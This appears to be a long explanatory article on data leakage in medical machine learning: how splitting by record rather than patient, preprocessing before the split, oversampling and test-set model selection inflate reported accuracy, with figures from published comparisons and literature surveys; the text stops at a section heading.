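# Undisclosed preprocessing and data splits in medical machine learning, and the leakage they hide

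## What is data leakage, and what must a paper say to rule it out?

Data leakage is an error in building or testing a machine-learning model in which information from the test data, or information that nobody would have at the moment of prediction, reaches the model during development. The model then scores higher on the test than it would on new patients. This matters in medicine because the test score is usually the main evidence that a model works. A typical paper presents a model that reads brain scans, heart tracings or blood results and agrees with the doctors' diagnosis in, say, 98% of test cases. Whether the model would do as well on new patients depends on how the researchers prepared the data, divided it and used it to choose the model, and many papers don't describe all of those steps.

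### Building and scoring a medical model

A model of this kind learns from examples. Researchers collect records, which may be whole scans, single slices of a scan, stretches of an electrocardiogram or rows in a table of laboratory values. Each record has a label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", that came from a doctor or a biopsy. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the model's outputs match the labels. A flexible model can match them by memorising individual records, so a good score on the records it was trained on is poor evidence that it will work on new patients. Researchers therefore keep some labelled records out of training and use them to test the model.

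Researchers need two sets of held-out data because building a model involves choosing between candidates as well as fitting them. They fit each candidate's parameters on the training set. They use the tuning set for model selection, which means comparing candidates that differ in network design, training settings, when training stops, or the cut-off above which an output counts as "ill". They compute the final score on the test set, and that score is fair only if they did not use the test set for fitting or model selection.

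Machine-learning researchers traditionally call the tuning set the "validation set", but to a doctor "validation" suggests the final proof. Of the papers surveyed in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, 58.7% used the word for the tuning step alone. A "validation accuracy" may therefore be a score that researchers used to pick their model. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) discourages the word and recommends "tuning" for the choice of model, "internal testing" for held-out data from the same source, and "external testing" for data from another source, such as another hospital.

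Medical datasets are often small, and a score from a test set of thirty patients is unreliable. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. In the five-fold version, researchers split the dataset into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test data once. If they also want to choose settings, they need nested cross-validation, in which an inner round of cross-validation on the four training parts picks the settings and the fifth part is used only for scoring. Few studies do this. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 systematic review, found ordinary cross-validation in about half of the studies and a single fixed split in 28.8%. Only 11 studies used the nested design, and 4% tested on a separate cohort.

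Preprocessing covers everything that happens to the data before training. Some steps are fixed and apply the same rule whatever the dataset contains, such as converting units or resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Other steps have to learn something from the data first. A researcher normalises a column of blood values by computing its mean and spread and rescaling every value by them. The researcher may also compute a median to fill in missing values, or select features by ranking the columns on how well they separate the ill from the healthy. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that a step is not fixed just because it uses the software's default setting. If the values it uses depend on the sample, it is a fitted step and belongs to the learning procedure, and the test score measures that whole procedure.

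### Causes and types of leakage

Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed 32 studies that applied image-recognition networks to brain MRI scans. They defined data leakage as the use of test data in any part of the training process and identified four causes:

- A wrong split puts data from one person on both sides. This happens when researchers cut a three-dimensional scan into slices and shuffle the slices, or when they treat repeat visits by one patient as separate cases.
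- A late split comes after a step that has already used all the data, such as feature selection or augmentation (the making of flipped, rotated or brightened copies to enlarge the training set).
- Biased transfer learning starts from a network that has already met the test subjects in an earlier task. A team might train a network to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy volunteers, then reuse it to tell people with mild cognitive impairment from the same volunteers.
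- The absence of an independent test set means that the data which chose the settings also supply the final score.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives a broader taxonomy of eight types of leakage, based on errors in 17 scientific fields. Four concern the separation of training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, selecting features on both sets together, and duplicate records. Apart from duplicates, these largely match what Wen and colleagues call a late split and a missing test set. The fifth type is the illegitimate feature, an input that gives the answer away, such as the use of blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The remaining three arise when the test set does not represent the cases that the claim is about. The test data may predate the training data,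 so that the model learns from the future. Training and test records may depend on each other, as when the same patient appears in both sets. Or the selection of test cases may make the model look better than it is, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 294 papers, and by May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

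Under the wider taxonomy, whether a test has leakage depends on what the paper claims. Baygin and colleagues likewise define leakage by the prediction time, target population and intended use rather than by a universal list of forbidden variables. Shuffling one person's heart recordings between training and test data is a fair test for a device that will learn its owner's heartbeat and then monitor that same owner. It is leakage if the paper claims that the model can diagnose people whose data it was not trained on, as most diagnostic papers do.

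### Five facts a reader needs

To rule leakage out, a reader has to trace every route by which test data could have reached the model. For the routes that run through preparation, splitting and selection, five facts are enough: which unit the authors split, where each preprocessing step fell relative to the split, which data each fitted step saw, which data guided model selection, and how often the authors consulted the test set. (Illegitimate features and flattering samples need other information, namely the list of inputs and the rules for including patients.)

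The unit of the split comes first because an error there is so hard to avoid by luck. Suppose a patient has *n* records and each record goes to the training set with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them land in training with probability pⁿ and all of them in the test set with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the patient stays in one piece is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the usual 80/20 split, *p* is 0.8. A patient with five records has them all on the same side of the split about 33% of the time, and a patient with 22 records about 0.7% of the time. Nearly all of that 33% comes from patients who land entirely in the training set and so don't appear in the test set. The score is affected when a test record's patient also has records in training, and the chance that the patient has none there is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For five records per patient, that is 0.16%. A random split of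 records therefore gives a test set with almost no new patients, even when each patient contributes only a handful of records.

Brunekreef (2024), in *reporting concerns on data leakage*, discusses a breast-cancer study with 3,107 MRI slices from 141 patients, or about 22 per patient. A patient-level split would put about 113 patients in the training set and 28 in the test set, each with all their slices. Randomly splitting the slices in the same proportion would keep all of a patient's slices together for only about one of the 141 patients. The slices were two to three millimetres thick, so neighbouring slices show nearly the same anatomy, and a network can recognise a patient from training and repeat the label it learned.

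Researchers can also inherit this kind of overlap from a public dataset's official split. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) audited the image collections used in much of the brain-tumour literature. One major source contains 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 each. The most widely used collection includes images from that source and has an official training and test split but no patient identifiers, so the team recovered the identifiers by matching images to the original release. Of the test images they could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who also had slices in the training set. Removing every test image with a near-duplicate in the training set barely changed the scores. This is evidence against duplicates being the source of the high scores, but it doesn't show how much the shared patients contribute, because other slices from those patients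 stayed in the test set.

The unit also determines how much evidence a study has. Baygin and colleagues consider 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people, 20 from each. If segments from one person correlate at 0.6, the usual approximation gives 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 48 independent observations. Readers can't estimate this number when a paper reports how many images it used but not how many patients they came from.

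The second fact a paper must report is whether each preprocessing step came before or after the split. If augmentation comes first, a scan can end up in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. Oversampling, which repeats or imitates cases of a rare disease to balance the classes, can cause the same problem. *bioLeak* (2026), which introduces a software package for finding such errors, notes that biomedical researchers often treat normalisation and the filtering of variables as preliminary data cleaning, separate from the modelling. Researchers who do this are likely to carry out these steps before the split.

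Readers need to know which data each fitted step used, as well as whether the split came before preprocessing. Resizing every image before the split is harmless because it uses no information from the other images, but a team that splits first can still leak information by computing one mean over both the training and test data. Feature selection does more harm than normalisation here because it uses the labels. Baygin and colleagues describe a dataset with 10,000 columns of pure noise and 60 random labels, in which some columns will match the labels by chance. If the researcher picks those columns using all 60 cases, the chance matches will persist in whichever cases are later used for testing. Ten-fold cross-validation has ten training sets, so normalisation and feature selection should be fitted ten times, once on each. A paper that reports only "ten-fold cross-validation" leaves readers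 unable to tell whether this was done. A paper can report these details briefly. For example, *Evidence-Guided Multimodal Risk Prediction Framework for Severe COVID-19 Outcomes* (2026) reports splitting by patient, preprocessing afterwards, and estimating the parameters for normalisation and missing values from the training cohort only.

Fourth, a reader needs to know which data guided model selection, including the choice of architecture, settings, stopping point and cut-off. Training a network for 100 rounds and keeping the round with the best test accuracy is selection on the test set, even if the network never trained on a test image. Wen and colleagues did not look for leakage through the choice of network architecture in their review, because the large majority of studies do not describe how the architecture was chosen.

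A paper must also say how many times the test set was consulted, because repeated use can inflate the reported result even when each use looks innocent. Suppose a team scores twenty models on the same 100 test patients, and each model would be right for 80% of patients in the long run. Chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of four points. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will be around 87%. The scores will spread less if the models fail on the same patients. If the paper reports only the best model, readers can't tell that the team tested nineteen others. In surgical AI, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) lists whether the test set was untouched as "unclear" in 37.2% of 43 cases.

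Authors can cover most of this in a paragraph or two. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* (2026) reports keeping all frames from one patient within one fold, using the separate test cohort only once, for the final evaluation, and applying augmentation during training.

### One sentence, two pipelines

An invented but ordinary description of a study's methods might read, "Images were normalised, augmented and divided 80/20." The study has 1,000 images, five from each of 200 patients. The example is simplified by assuming that the team fixed every setting in advance and so needs no tuning set.

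In a sound pipeline, the team first splits the patients at random, with 160 for training and 40 for testing, which gives 800 training images and 200 test images. It computes the mean and spread of pixel brightness from the training images alone and uses those two numbers to rescale both sets. It then makes three altered copies of each training image, so the model trains on 3,200 images. It makes no copies of the test images, none of which come from patients in the training set.

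In a leaky pipeline, the team rescales all 1,000 images using their overall mean and spread before splitting them. It then makes three altered copies of each, shuffles the resulting 4,000 images, and assigns 3,200 to training and 800 to the test set. Each test image has three other versions from the same original, and the chance that all three are also in the test set is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of the test images have another version in the training data. Each patient now has 20 images, and by the formula above, about 1.2% of patients, or two or three of the 200, have all their images on one side of the split. Those patients are almost certainly all in the training set, so the test set almost certainly contains no new patients.

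The sentence fits both teams, since each normalised, augmented and divided 80/20, and each trained on 3,200 images. The order of the verbs suggests the leaky version, but a paper may not list operations in the order the team carried them out. The sentence also fits pipelines in between. The team could have split by patient or by image, normalised before or after the split, and augmented before or after it. Only one of these eight combinations avoids all three faults.

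The faults are not equally serious. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on eight tabular datasets, using simple models. Normalising before the split changed the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on average, while copying a fifth of the test records into the training set raised it by 1.5 points. Sharma cautions against extending the result on normalisation to every preprocessing step that ignores the labels. But if it carries over to images, the first verb in the invented sentence matters little. The danger is in the second verb and in the omission of "by patient" after "divided".

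### Results that nobody can rerun, wrong results, and results that nobody can judge

Leakage is often discussed as a problem of reproducibility, a term that is used too broadly. In its narrow sense, computational reproducibility, it means that others can run a study's code on its data and get the reported numbers. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* uses roughly this sense, with the caveat that the same code can give different results in a different software environment. A study fails here if its code is missing, its data are private or the program no longer runs, but none of these problems makes its result false.

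The leaky pipeline above would produce the same inflated score every time, on any computer. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* also rejects re-computation as too narrow a definition. Outside medicine, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had complete code and data available. They found leakage in four, which were the only four that reported a large advantage for complex models over an old statistical method. The advantage almost disappeared once they corrected the errors.

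The third failure is a result that nobody can judge, because the text, like the invented sentence, fits a sound study and a leaky one equally well. Wen and colleagues labelled leakage "clear" where they could see it in the text, "none detected" where they found no sign of it, and "unclear" where the authors had not explained enough. An unclear study may be sound, and a high score does not prove leakage, since some diagnoses are easy for a machine. A full description does not make a study right either, but if authors report that they shuffled slices at random, readers can recognise the leak and discount the score. If the authors write only "divided 80/20", readers cannot tell whether to discount it.

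## How much can one undisclosed step change the result?

Researchers can measure how much a missing detail could inflate a result by scoring the same model on the same data twice, once with a sound procedure and once with a leaky one that also fits the paper's description. The difference between the two scores is the inflation. In published comparisons it ranges from zero to about fifty percentage points of accuracy, and much of the variation depends on which detail is missing.

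### Splitting by slice or by patient

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, checked a published result in which a network distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy volunteers with 96% accuracy. They took brain scans of the same 200 people, kept the eight most detailed slices of each scan, and trained three standard image-recognition networks. They scored each network by nested cross-validation under two splits, one that kept all of a person's slices together and one that shuffled the slices regardless of whose they were.

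They repeated the comparison on 200 people from a second Alzheimer's collection (ADNI), on 200 from a Parkinson's collection (PPMI), and on datasets of 34 people, a common size in clinical research. The small Alzheimer's datasets were drawn at random from the 200 people in the first comparison, and the small Parkinson's dataset came from a hospital in Versilia, Italy. Half the people in every dataset were ill, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on test slices, averaged over the three networks.

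| Dataset | People | Split by patient | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 67% | 97% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | 68% | 96% |
| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 48% | 95% |
| Alzheimer's (draws from OASIS) | 34 | 55% | 99% |
| Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | 49% | 95% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 51% | 95% |

Networks that did no better than guessing on new Parkinson's patients scored about 95% when the slices were shuffled across the training and test sets. With 34 people instead of 200, patient-level accuracy for Alzheimer's fell by about 12 points, as expected with less training data, but slice-level accuracy rose by more than two points. A leaky split can therefore make a small study look better than a larger one.

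The last row comes from a control experiment in which Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 people in the first dataset a random label, "Alzheimer's" or "healthy", and used it for all eight of that person's slices. Nothing in a brain scan could predict such a label, and accuracy was close to 50% with a patient-level split but still about 95% with a slice-level split. The networks could only have reached 95% by recognising people from their slices in the training set and repeating the labels. The slice-level split gave 97% with the true labels, so an accuracy in the mid-nineties from such a split is almost no evidence that a network learned anything about the disease.

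The size of the gap depends on the network. Yagis and colleagues' networks overfitted, and they acknowledge that measures against overfitting might have raised the patient-level scores and narrowed the gap. They also cite a comparison by Wen and colleagues on 666 people from ADNI, in which accuracy rose from 79% with a patient-level split to 100% with a slice-level one. That gap is smaller than theirs and starts from a higher baseline, but it is still 21 percentage points.

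### Why the gap is smaller for seizures than for Alzheimer's disease

Brookshire and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, ran the same kind of comparison on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Researchers usually cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate example. Brookshire and colleagues used two published network designs without changing or tuning them, and varied only the data split.

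The first network was trained to distinguish 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no impairment on testing. Each person contributed five minutes of recording, cut into two-second segments. Test accuracy was 99.8% when the segments were shuffled and 53.0% when each person's segments were kept together. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure, 43.1% to 64.8%, included the 50% expected from guessing.

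The second network classified 1.5-second segments by whether they contained an epileptic seizure, using data from 14 patients with 47 seizures between them. Its accuracy was 79.1% with shuffled segments and 65.1% with a patient-level split, a gap of 14 points compared with 47 points for the first network.

The two gaps differ because an Alzheimer's label applies to the whole person, while a seizure label applies only to a segment. All segments from one person carry the same Alzheimer's label, so a network can classify them correctly by recognising the person. A seizure patient has segments with and without seizures, and Brookshire and colleagues selected equal amounts of each from every patient. Recognising the patient therefore did not help by itself, and the network had to learn something about seizures.

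Having the same patients in the training and test data still improved the seizure model's results, and Brookshire and colleagues suggest two reasons. Neighbouring segments of a single seizure can fall on both sides of the split, and a network can learn what seizures look like in one particular patient, which may not apply to other patients. A reader who doesn't know the unit of the split should therefore worry most about papers on diagnosing a lasting condition, where leakage could account for the entire result.

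The gap also depends on how high the score already is without leakage. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, studied optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image tissue in very thin layers. Adjacent images are almost identical, including their noise. When a small network classified breast tissue as cancerous or healthy, its accuracy was 93.5% with data split by patient or volume and 97.8% with data split by image. The task was already easy, so leakage added only about four points. On a dataset of eye diseases, the same change in split raised the network's accuracy from 60.3% to 89.9%.

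Tampu and colleagues also measured how much an inherited split can inflate a score, using a popular public collection of eye images. In the collection's second version, 92% of the test data overlapped with the training data. The network scored 91.1% on that split and 66.9% when they divided the same collection properly, a difference of 24 points.

Repeat visits cause the same problem even when a network is trained on whole scans. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, trained a three-dimensional network on scans from 111 people, many with several visits, to classify them as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's. Accuracy on one common type of MRI scan was 67% when the data were split by patient and 97% when visits by the same person could fall on both sides of the split.

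Rumala then tested the trained networks on 26 new people. Those trained with the patient-level procedure scored 42%, and those trained with the record-level procedure scored 39%. Guessing would score 33%, since the three groups were equally large. The two procedures had produced about equally poor models, despite the thirty-point gap in their reported scores. The reported patient-level score was also 25 points too high, which Rumala attributes mainly to the small number of patients. With only 26 people in the final test, neither figure is precise, but the result is a reason to be cautious about patient-level scores from small studies.

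### Oversampling and augmentation before the split

For the other steps, most comparisons use a different measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A 0.10 gap in AUC is not the same as a ten-point gap in accuracy, so the two can be compared only roughly.

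Oversampling has the largest measured effect among the steps that come before training. The most common method, SMOTE, creates artificial patients with the rarer outcome by interpolating between a real patient and that patient's nearest neighbours. If researchers do this before splitting the data, the model trains on some artificial patients that are nearly identical to real patients in the test set and have the same labels.

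Radiomics turns a medical scan into numbers describing, for example, the shape and texture of a tumour. In *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2024) found that, across 15 public datasets, oversampling before cross-validation raised the AUC by up to 0.34 compared with oversampling inside each training set. Undersampling, which balances the classes by discarding patients from the larger one, changed the AUC by at most 0.04, since it creates no copies. On simulated random data, oversampling before cross-validation gave an AUC of up to 0.90, while the correct procedure gave about 0.5.

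The effect grew with class imbalance, the number of patients in the larger class divided by the number in the smaller. Demircioğlu's rule of thumb is an extra 0.10 in AUC for each unit of imbalance. He applied it to a study that reported an AUC of 0.85 for finding bone metastases that radiologists cannot see on CT scans. The researchers had oversampled the data before splitting it, and the imbalance was about 2.3. Demircioğlu estimated that the true AUC was between 0.65 and 0.70.

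This correction is rough because the effect varied between datasets, but a second study he discusses contains its own comparison. The researchers predicted lung metastases in patients with thyroid cancer, and 212 of the 9,738 patients had them. They resampled the data before training and reported 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu attributes most of that difference to leakage. Readers can make corrections like these only when a paper states the order of its steps.

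The evidence on augmentation is weaker. Rumala also tested a split made after flipping and slightly rotating the scans. Accuracy was 81% on one type of MRI scan and 89% on another, compared with 67% and 62% with a patient-level split. The 81% figure varied by about 12 points between folds. The experiment can't separate the effect of augmenting before splitting from the effect of shared patients, because a copy of a scan belongs to the same patient as the original, so putting them on opposite sides also breaks the patient-level split.

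### Feature selection and other steps that use the labels

Feature selection can cause leakage even when each patient has only one record. Demircioğlu tested this on ten radiomic datasets in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (2021). Choosing the features from all patients before cross-validation, rather than within it, raised the AUC by up to 0.15. In both versions, he normalised the data and filled in missing values outside the cross-validation, because neither step uses the outcome and he expected their influence to be small.

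Two benchmarks from 2026 tested that assumption and compared many kinds of leakage under one design. Sharma's 600 paired comparisons also covered steps that use the labels. Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) is much larger, with 28 core experiments across 2,047 tabular datasets, which have a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. Neither benchmark contains medical images, and few of the tables are medical.

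In both benchmarks, steps that use the labels inflated the results. Sharma added columns of noise to every dataset and found that selecting features on all the data raised AUC by an average of 0.019. In Roth, selecting features before the split added only 0.001 on ordinary tables, but it added 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, and up to 0.10 where there were about as many columns as rows. More columns offer more chance matches with the labels, and a radiomic dataset often has more columns than patients, so the inflation in radiomics can be much higher.

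Target encoding is less familiar but leaked more in Sharma's tests. It replaces a category, such as a hospital ward, with the average outcome of the patients in it. If that average includes the test patients, the encoded value partly reveals each test patient's own outcome. Sharma built a category that had no relation to the outcome, and encoding it before the split still added 2.4 points of AUC on average. The effect was 5.9 points with about two rows per category and 0.6 with fifty, because each test label has less influence on an average of more rows. Roth measured a similar average effect of 2.1 points.

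Duplicates can cause leakage without a fitted step, and their effect depends on the model. Sharma's 1.5-point rise from copied test rows was an average. Random forests (large groups of decision trees) gained 2.6 points, and logistic regression, a much more rigid method, gained 0.7. Roth found the same pattern across six algorithms, with the largest gains in those that can fit individual rows. Roth expects neural networks without safeguards against memorising to gain at least as much as random forests.

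### Choosing the model on the data that score it

Even when a paper accurately describes a patient-level split, much of the inflation in its results can stay hidden. In *Hazards of data leakage in machine learning*, Samala and colleagues (2020) correctly divided mammograms from 1,882 patients, by patient, into training, validation and sequestered test sets. They then used the validation score to guide the choice of features. That score ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, depending on how much of the data they used, but the method could reach only about 0.72 on the sequestered patients. A paper that accurately reported the validation score and the patient-level split could therefore still overstate performance by up to 0.27.

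Roth reports smaller gaps for the same kind of error. When Roth scored ten model configurations on the test data and kept the best, its AUC was on average 0.040 higher than that of a randomly chosen configuration, and it was higher on 92% of the datasets. Some of this gain is real, because the best of the ten may well be a better model, but Roth estimates that about 90% of it was luck at the median dataset size, assuming that differences between random seeds are pure noise. Using the test set only to decide when to stop training added 0.008 to the AUC.

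A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, so choosing the best of several seeds is almost by definition selecting for luck. Roth reports that the best of ten seeds gave an average gain of 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another, without reconciling the two. The gain nearly disappeared above 5,000 rows but averaged 0.137 on subsets of 50 rows, and medical studies often have closer to 50 patients than 5,000. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues compared five forms of leakage on brain-connectivity data in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (2024). According to Roth, they also found that leakage was worse in small datasets.

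Using the same round of cross-validation both to tune and to score a model is a milder version of this fault, and how much it matters is less settled. Wainer and Cawley compared ordinary with nested cross-validation and found no difference that mattered in practice. But Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, notes that their datasets had more samples than features, while radiomic data usually have more features than samples.

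### Normalisation and missing values

Roth's results agree with Sharma's near-zero figure for normalisation. The difference was 0.000 across all 2,047 datasets, and 0.005 when Roth cut the datasets to 50 rows. He concludes that textbooks focus most on the least important fault. Filling missing values with the median of all the data, which only Sharma tested, changed the AUC by −0.1 points on average, so the leaky version did slightly worse.

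This is good evidence for tables of independent rows, and readers of studies that use such tables can reasonably worry less about these two steps. It applies less well to hospital data, because Sharma removed 20% of the values completely at random, while a missing blood test in a hospital often means that the doctor saw no reason to order it. Roth says his study does not cover informative gaps of this kind. Sharma's caution about other steps that ignore the labels is based on theoretical work by Moscovich and Rosset, who showed that such steps can bias a score in either direction.

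The benchmarks provide less evidence about the effect of splitting data by record instead of by person. Sharma did not test data with several records per person. Roth tested the effect on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks, and found a gap of about 0.01. He notes that most public tables have lost their identifying columns, and expects larger effects in clinical data with patient identifiers. The older experiments by Yagis, Tampu and Rumala therefore remain more relevant for medical images, and Roth leaves open whether his ranking applies to images.

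### Is a patient-level split always right?

All of these comparisons treat the patient-level score as the valid one. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued for this in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, and the paper's two reviewers published replies.

Saeb and colleagues trained random forests to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone motion-sensor recordings of 30 people. With a record-level split, the error was about 2% however many people they included. With a patient-level split, it was 27% for two people and fell to about 7% as they included and trained on more people. They also simulated patients and measured the true error by testing the models on ten new ones. The patient-level estimate was close to the true error, but the record-level estimate was much too low. The difference shrank as the number of simulated patients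 grew, because individuals are harder to recognise among more patients.

An example with four imaginary people illustrates the mechanism. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a patient-level test gives about 50% accuracy. But if each person has ten recordings and the test splits them at random between training and test sets, a model can score 100% by learning that whoever walks at 0.4 is healthy.

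Max Little, one of the reviewers, disagreed with the general rule. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, he argues that cross-validation assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. If each person's records form their own cluster but are otherwise independent, a random split of records satisfies this assumption. A patient-level split breaks it because the test set contains clusters missing from the training set, so the model may underfit and the score may be too low. He adds that no split removes other confounding. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can pass a patient-level test by detecting age.

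The point about age is correct, and it limits what a patient-level split can prove. The statistical argument is weaker as a defence of diagnostic papers, because Little's assumption holds for new records from people already in the dataset, while each new patient is a new cluster. A diagnostic model will therefore face the mismatch he objects to when it is used in a clinic. If patient-level scores were too low, models should do better on new people than those scores predict. In Rumala's small test they did worse, and in the simulation by Saeb and colleagues the patient-level estimate was the more accurate of the two.

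Some models, such as a device that learns its owner's heartbeat, are meant for patients they have already seen, and a patient-level split is the wrong test for them. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a systematic review, describes a study that developed and tested a separate model for each participant. It also describes one that used cross-validation without reporting whether the folds kept participants apart, so a reader can't tell whether its score applies to new participants or only to those the model has already seen.

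Even when a model will be used on patients it was trained on, splitting their records at random usually overestimates its performance. Saeb and colleagues and the other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, both say that the test records should come later in time than the training records, so that the model doesn't learn from the future. A random split of records is suitable only when the patient is known and the order of the records doesn't matter. Brookshire and colleagues also note that a seizure detector built for one patient needs a large set of labelled recordings from that patient before it is useful.

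Varoquaux applies the same reasoning to hospitals, arguing that a model that has to work at a new site should be tested on whole sites held out of training. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a blind contest to detect autism from brain scans, in which the best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80 on the organisers' private data and 0.72 on data from a hospital added afterwards.

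Little also proposed running both splits and comparing the scores, which is compatible with his opponents' position. A large gap suggests that the model may be identifying people. If papers reported both scores, readers would not have to estimate the gap from other people's experiments.

### Which missing fact can hide the most?

The table ranks undisclosed details by how much researchers have found each one to inflate results, giving most weight to experiments on medical data. The order of neighbouring rows is approximate because some experiments used accuracy and others used AUC. The ranking assumes that the paper claims its model can diagnose new patients.

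| What the paper leaves out | Inflation on medical data | Inflation on general tabular data (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the split was by patient or by record | About 27 to 47 points of accuracy for a lasting diagnosis from brain scans or EEG (Yagis and colleagues; Brookshire and colleagues); 14 for seizures; 4 to 30 in optical coherence tomography (Tampu and colleagues) | About 0.01 AUC, on one non-medical dataset (Roth) |
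| Whether oversampling or augmentation came before the split | Up to 0.34 AUC for oversampling (Demircioğlu); 14 to 27 points of accuracy for augmentation, in one small study that also mixed patients (Rumala) | No clear figure |
| Whether the reported score comes from data that guided model selection | 0.03 to 0.27 AUC (Samala and colleagues) | 0.04 AUC for the best of ten configurations (Roth) |
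| Which data the authors used to select features | Up to 0.15 AUC (Demircioğlu) | About 0.02 AUC on average with many columns, up to 0.10 (Sharma; Roth) |
| How many times the authors scored the test set | No separate measurement | 0.016 to 0.045 AUC for the best of ten seeds; far more with 50 rows, almost none above 5,000 (Roth) |
| Which data supplied the values for normalisation and for filling gaps | No separate measurement | About zero (Sharma for both; Roth for normalisation) |

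## How many published studies leave the question open?

Several teams have each read the published papers in one specialty and sorted them by whether they contain leakage. The share with leakage ranges from about 1% in one survey to almost 90% in another. Some of this spread reflects real differences in data and habits between specialties, and some comes from how the reviewers treated studies that don't report enough to judge whether leakage occurred.

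### Three ways to treat an unclear study

Wen and colleagues labeled unclear studies separately. Their table of 32 studies on Alzheimer's disease has 16 entries with no leakage detected, 10 with unclear leakage and 7 with clear leakage. The entries add up to 33 because one study, by Bäckström and colleagues, appears twice. Bäckström and colleagues deliberately split their data by image to measure the effect of leakage, and accuracy was about 8 points higher than with a patient-level split. Wen and colleagues state in their abstract that more than half of the papers may have suffered from leakage, which is true only if this deliberate demonstration counts (17 of 32). Without it the figure is exactly half, and in 10 of those 16 studies leakage is only possible, because it can't be ruled out from the text.

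They also recorded which fault they suspected. For six of the ten unclear studies, they could not tell whether there was a test set separate from the data used to choose settings. Only three were unclear about whether one person's scans could fall on both sides of the split. Reviewers who checked only the unit of the split would have had no reason to question the other seven.

Brookshire and colleagues surveyed 63 studies that applied deep learning to EEG and counted most omissions as leaks. If authors wrote that they cut recordings into segments but did not mention keeping each person's segments together, the team labelled the study as using a record-level split. They reserved "unclear" for papers where they could not tell whether the model had trained on segments. Their table lists 39 studies with record-level splits, 17 with patient-level splits, 3 with both, and 4 unclear.

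The rule is a reasonable guess, because keeping patients together takes an extra step and authors who took it have good reason to mention it. But some of the 39 describe a record-level split and others describe no unit at all. The table doesn't separate them, so it doesn't show how many of the 63 studies Wen and colleagues would have called unclear. The record-level label also covers some studies in which shared patients may be legitimate, including three seizure studies that, according to Brookshire and colleagues, trained a separate model for each patient.

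Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, cite this survey as finding leakage in over 70% of studies, which is a stronger claim than the survey made. Brookshire and colleagues wrote that 17 of the 63 studies, or 27%, unambiguously avoided leakage between patients. The figure of over 70% counts all the other studies, including four that were unclear and three that used both splits. Studies with only a record-level label make up 62%.

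A third approach is to exclude unclear studies. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, included only papers with enough methodological detail to assess how the data were handled. This and their other criteria reduced 2,368 records to 44 studies. They rated 27 of these as low risk for leakage, 6 as high risk and 11 as moderate risk. They used "moderate" for studies with ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, so the rating reflects uncertainty about whether leakage occurred, not how much. A quarter of the sample was therefore unclear even after a screening meant to remove such papers. Racz and Csukly used the same scheme in their own survey, but named the categories more plainly as leakage present, absent, or impossible to determine.

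### How far the count moves

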